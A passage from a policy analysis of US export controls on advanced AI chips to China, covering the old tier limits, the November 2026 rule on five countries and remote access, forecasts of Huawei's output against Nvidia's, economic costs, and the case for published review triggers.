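| Two | Most of the world | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per order with little paperwork, and about 50,000 per country under ordinary licences |
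| Three | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | No chips |

Companies that passed security checks could exceed the limits in tier-two countries. A company from a tier-one country needed one approval to build in all tier-two countries, while a company from a tier-two country needed a separate approval for each.

The export-control tiers grouped countries by how much the US government trusted them, which had little to do with their AI capability. India and the United Arab Emirates were both in tier two, although India ranked third on Stanford's latest tool and the Emirates had ranked fourth or fifth on earlier versions.

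The limits would have become outdated because the rule set them as fixed amounts of compute. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025 to about 22 million H100-equivalents, so a limit of 50,000 fell from about 0.7 percent of the total when the rule appeared to 0.2 percent a year later. If the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, the same limit would be less than 0.04 percent by the end of 2027. Chips are also becoming more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 equals about 3.9 H100s, so a limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents would allow a country fewer than 13,000 of them. Heim said in January 2025 that officials would have to keep moving any fixed threshold because computing power improves exponentially.

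Some countries would have reached the limit almost immediately. If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE use Nvidia's GB200 chips, they will hold about 210,000 H100-equivalents, four times the Emirates' limit, so the project would have needed special approval. The rule also did not account for the Iranian strikes, which changed how safe the Gulf looked as a place for American chips.

The tiers might also have done little about Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which Heim said the rule didn't cover. ChinaTalk later estimated that they rented just over a million H100-equivalents, which equals the combined limits of about twenty countries, so the limits would have made such large deals harder. But an American cloud company with approval to build anywhere could have exceeded them and rented the chips to Chinese customers. ByteDance was already one of Oracle's largest customers.

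The Trump administration's stated objections included the ranking itself. According to Kharon, a research firm, the Commerce Department complained that the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". A low place in this ranking would have limited the AI chips a country could buy, whereas governments can ignore a low place in Stanford's.

The department took 18 months to produce the replacement it had promised. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

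### Five countries instead of three tiers

The rule of November 16 formally rescinds most of the tier system and names only Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips there because, according to the rule, these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Sales to American companies with data centres in the five countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

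This list is easier to defend than the tiers because it requires a narrower judgement. Officials can check whether chips sent to Malaysia stay there, but they can't easily test a judgement about a country's general trustworthiness. The rule still ranks companies to some extent, since a Malaysian firm needs a licence for chips that an American firm in Malaysia can import without one.

A new section of the rule also limits remote access. Exporters need a licence for any chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the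 numbers it works with. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is equivalent to roughly 195 average Nvidia chips made in 2026, which would fit in three racks.

Like the old tier limits, this threshold will apply to ever smaller installations unless officials raise it. It is already low enough to cover almost any serious AI project, and data centres that share work over a network count as a single installation.

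Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that online retailers and social media companies use. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is among the biggest Chinese renters of foreign compute, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how officials distinguish a recommendation system from a cluster that trains AI models.

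The controls are also spreading beyond chips. In 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

### How much compute can Huawei make?

The second forecast behind the controls concerns Chinese supply, and most published estimates focus on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

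Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 will use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, 80,000 will use memory smuggled in 2026, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can already make in volume. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then uses only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of Nvidia's.

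These two figures, under 4 percent in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028, don't show a decline, because the first includes every kind of memory and the second includes only Chinese HBM. Counting only Chinese HBM, Huawei's share doubles from about half a percent in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028.

| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
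| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total output | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The narrower basis also leaves out the chips with slower Chinese memory. Each has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so counting them would raise the all-Chinese share for 2026 to about 2 percent. Huawei's published plans don't include these chips in later years, but Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage could change those plans.

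In Epoch AI's calculations, Huawei's AI chip output stays far below Nvidia's even with large-scale smuggling or a rapid expansion of Chinese memory production. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as its domestic suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei's output reaches 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

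Huawei does better on other measures. Its best 2026 chip may cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's comparable chip, and at that price could match it in memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a trained model, so the 4 percent probably understates how much AI Huawei's chips could serve. But Huawei's weak software makes its chips less useful. Even with Huawei's engineers on site, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them, so it went back to Nvidia.

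McGuire's forecast from December 2025 gives an early check on how well such estimates hold up.

| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

McGuire called his high case of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 very aggressive because it doubled the highest public estimates. Less than a year later, Epoch AI also estimated 800,000 for 2025. So pessimists underestimated Huawei's chip output by half, but they were still about right on its share of compute, because Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling Huawei's output barely narrows it.

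### A faster forecast

*Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, forecasts that China will break free of foreign constraints on AI chips in 2027 or 2028 and on the most advanced type of memory in 2028. Its main evidence is revenue. Huawei's AI chip revenue rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, growing about 3.2-fold a year. Futurum says this is faster than Nvidia's growth from the same starting point.

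The two forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Futurum estimates when China can make what it needs without foreign suppliers, while Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei will make compared with Nvidia. China could stop needing foreign suppliers in 2028 and still produce 1 percent as much as Nvidia. The forecasts roughly agree on memory quality, since Huawei's plans imply that its suppliers' memory will be close to the most advanced type by the end of 2028.

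Futurum and Epoch AI disagree mainly on whether past growth is a guide to future growth. Futurum relies on revenue from a period when Huawei was using up foreign parts. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of chip wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. Growth that relies on a stockpile usually ends when the stockpile runs out. Gabon's boom similarly depended on oil. Epoch AI instead starts from factory capacity, estimating how many memory wafers Chinese companies can process and how many will work.

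Huawei's revenue growth may already have slowed. The company expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up 60 percent from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That is less than the $18.9 billion Huawei would earn in a year at the rate of Futurum's last quarter, so either the two sources count different products or growth stopped soon after Futurum's data ended.

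A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about a Huawei paper, makes a different case for faster progress. Huawei connects 384 of its chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and the commenter thinks this could rival Nvidia's hardware within one to three years if cost doesn't matter and everything works. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. One good system could train a strong model, but serving a country takes thousands. McGuire estimates that even in his high case Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

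The forecast that China will stay behind is therefore fairly safe until about 2028 and much less so after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would let it fit more computing power on a chip without the advanced lithography machines it cannot buy. American controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. Nvidia will probably stack its own, denser layers in 2028, so Huawei might still trail, but forecasters can't calculate Huawei's success rate from the number of memory wafers.

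### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls cite Chinese companies' own statements as evidence that they work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites similar statements from Alibaba and Tencent, and calls compute China's main chokepoint. The analyst Gregory Allen also estimates that the controls have held SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the low tens of thousands of advanced wafers a month, compared with the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

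This is persuasive evidence that the controls reduce China's compute. They may not reduce its capability as much, because scarcity also makes engineers more careful. DeepSeek reprogrammed part of each H800 chip to make up for its slow connections, and its model R1 appeared to rival OpenAI's o1. ICLE points out that the engineers could have spent that time on something else.

Critics emphasise lost sales. Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The Asia Society cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they are meant to protect.

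The most detailed estimate of those costs is *Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants to keep the controls to a minimum. American firms sold about $77 billion of chips in China in 2024. ITIF assumes they lose all of those sales and continue to spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development. Their research spending would then fall by about $14 billion, or a quarter. After five years, the American share of the world chip market would be 38 percent instead of 48, and the industry would have nearly 100,000 fewer jobs.

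These numbers are for a ban on selling any chips to China, which ITIF calls hypothetical. Logic chips, the category that includes AI processors, make up only $26 billion of the $77 billion, and most of the rest is memory, analog chips and sensors that companies can still sell. In ITIF's mildest scenario, firms lose 10 percent of their Chinese revenue, and research spending falls by about $1.4 billion, or 2.4 percent.

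The model also assumes that nobody else buys the chips. That may be right for sensors, but AI chips have been in such short supply that Nvidia could sell many of them elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, quoted by ICLE, similarly said that chip equipment makers replaced lost Chinese sales within a few quarters and had two of their best years under the controls.

ITIF warns that controls will help Chinese firms catch up, but its model can't test this because it divides the lost American sales among other countries' firms according to their 2022 market shares. Chinese firms therefore get only $9 billion of the $77 billion, and their world market share after five years is 7.5 percent instead of 6.3 percent. South Korean firms gain more than twice as much as Chinese ones. The model also assumes that Washington lets foreign firms take over the sales, but American rules can cover goods that foreign companies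 make with American technology, and officials have used them to stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for China.

A better argument for substitution is that Chinese companies improve Huawei's products by using them. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia's software became good because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and Chinese companies with no alternative could do the same for Huawei. This will take years, and so far Chinese companies choose Nvidia when they can get it. In the short run, extra demand can't raise Huawei's output much, because Huawei is short of memory.

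ICLE points to another drawback of export controls. China's economy is now more exposed than America's to a break in chip supplies, but if China stops relying on Taiwanese chips, it will have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

### If China's growth slows anyway

Evidence that GDP growth regresses to the mean gives little support for the idea that the controls are unnecessary because China would fall short without them. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue is less than 0.1 percent of China's GDP, so the government could pay for a much larger chip industry even if the economy grew slowly.

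Chip output may follow the usual pattern. In Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output advantage over Huawei halves between 2026 and 2028, so the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's grows about 1.4-fold each year. If that continued, Huawei would match Nvidia's yearly output about 13 years after 2028. If Huawei's growth advantage shrank by a tenth each year, its output would never exceed about a third of Nvidia's. These growth rates already reflect the controls on equipment and memory, so they can't show what would happen if Washington lifted those controls.

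Slow growth in Chinese production also makes a ban on finished chips more effective, because China has no other large source of them. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China 4.5 million H200s in 2027, each about equal to an H100 in arithmetic speed. If Nvidia sold the same number in 2028 and Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents, a ban would remove 82 percent of the combined supply. If Huawei made 11 million, the ban would remove only 29 percent.

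Supporters and sceptics of the controls are partly arguing about different aims. Slow Chinese growth makes the controls less necessary if the aim is to stop China from overtaking the United States, but more effective if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run at all.

### Rules that expect to be wrong

Both the ban and its relaxation have relied on a single forecast. McGuire writes that the administration approved H200 exports partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, but his figures and Epoch AI's contradict that view of Huawei. ICLE recommends that officials state their forecasts openly, choose metrics for checking them, and reassess the policy regularly.

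A simple example with assumed scores shows when this helps. Free sales score 0. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, a ban keeps China short of compute for years and scores 6. If it grows quickly, the ban mostly costs American firms revenue and scores −4. A third policy starts with the ban but commits officials to review it when Chinese output passes a published level. With fast growth, they lift the ban early, which limits the loss to 1 point. Flexibility also reduces credibility, which lowers the third policy's score by 1 point whether growth is slow or fast.

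| Policy | Slow Chinese chip growth | Fast Chinese chip growth | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | +6 | −4 | +1 |
| Free sales | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban with stated triggers | +5 | −2 | +1.5 |

The points are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. The policy with triggers is best when the chance of slow growth is between 29 and 67 percent. Outside that range, a fixed policy is better. If the loss of credibility counts for 2 points instead of 1, the policy with triggers is never the best.

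A good trigger would give early warning and be hard to dispute. Chinese HBM production is a candidate, because memory limits Huawei's output and Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. SemiAnalysis forecasts, which Epoch AI uses, that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. If it started 100,000 a month by the end of 2027, a year early, the case for banning sales of older Nvidia chips would be weaker. Officials could also define their limits relative to the world's stock of compute or to the best current chip, so that they don't tighten by accident.

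Estimates of how many AI chips China makes can be badly wrong. In June, the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000 that year. Chinese production would have passed a trigger of 500,000 by one estimate but not the other, so the rule would have to specify who counts the chips and how. Companies that want the ban lifted would also have a reason to exaggerate Huawei's progress, and Beijing might too. McGuire thinks China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

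The credibility of export controls matters because foreign governments and companies plan around them. Japan and the Netherlands make essential chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch company ASML made 29 percent of its 2023 sales in China. Their governments have less reason to give up such sales if Washington might relax its own limits the following year. If Chinese companies think Nvidia's chips may become unavailable again, they will keep buying Huawei's even when Washington allows exports, so a policy that switches back and forth can encourage substitution without keeping much compute out of China. Advance warning also lets buyers stockpile, as they did with memory in 2024.

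American policy already has much of this drawback, even without triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the decisions of January 2026 as sending "mixed signals". The November rule followed a scandal at Nvidia rather than new evidence about Chinese production. The Commerce Department's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. President Trump described the dispute between the two departments as a choice between being friendly with China and having "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. Published triggers would be more predictable if officials followed them.

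Congress could make that more likely by passing Senate bills that would let it review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and have the Commerce Department track where chips go. Tracking would also improve the data that any trigger depends on. But new restrictions need to take effect quickly to keep buyers from stockpiling first. The November rule took effect within three days because the department issued it as an "interim final" rule, which lets an agency skip much of the usual process and is often meant for emergencies (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). Officials could keep using such rules to tighten controls and use published triggers only to loosen them. Foreign buyers would then know what would end a restriction, but not when to expect a new one.
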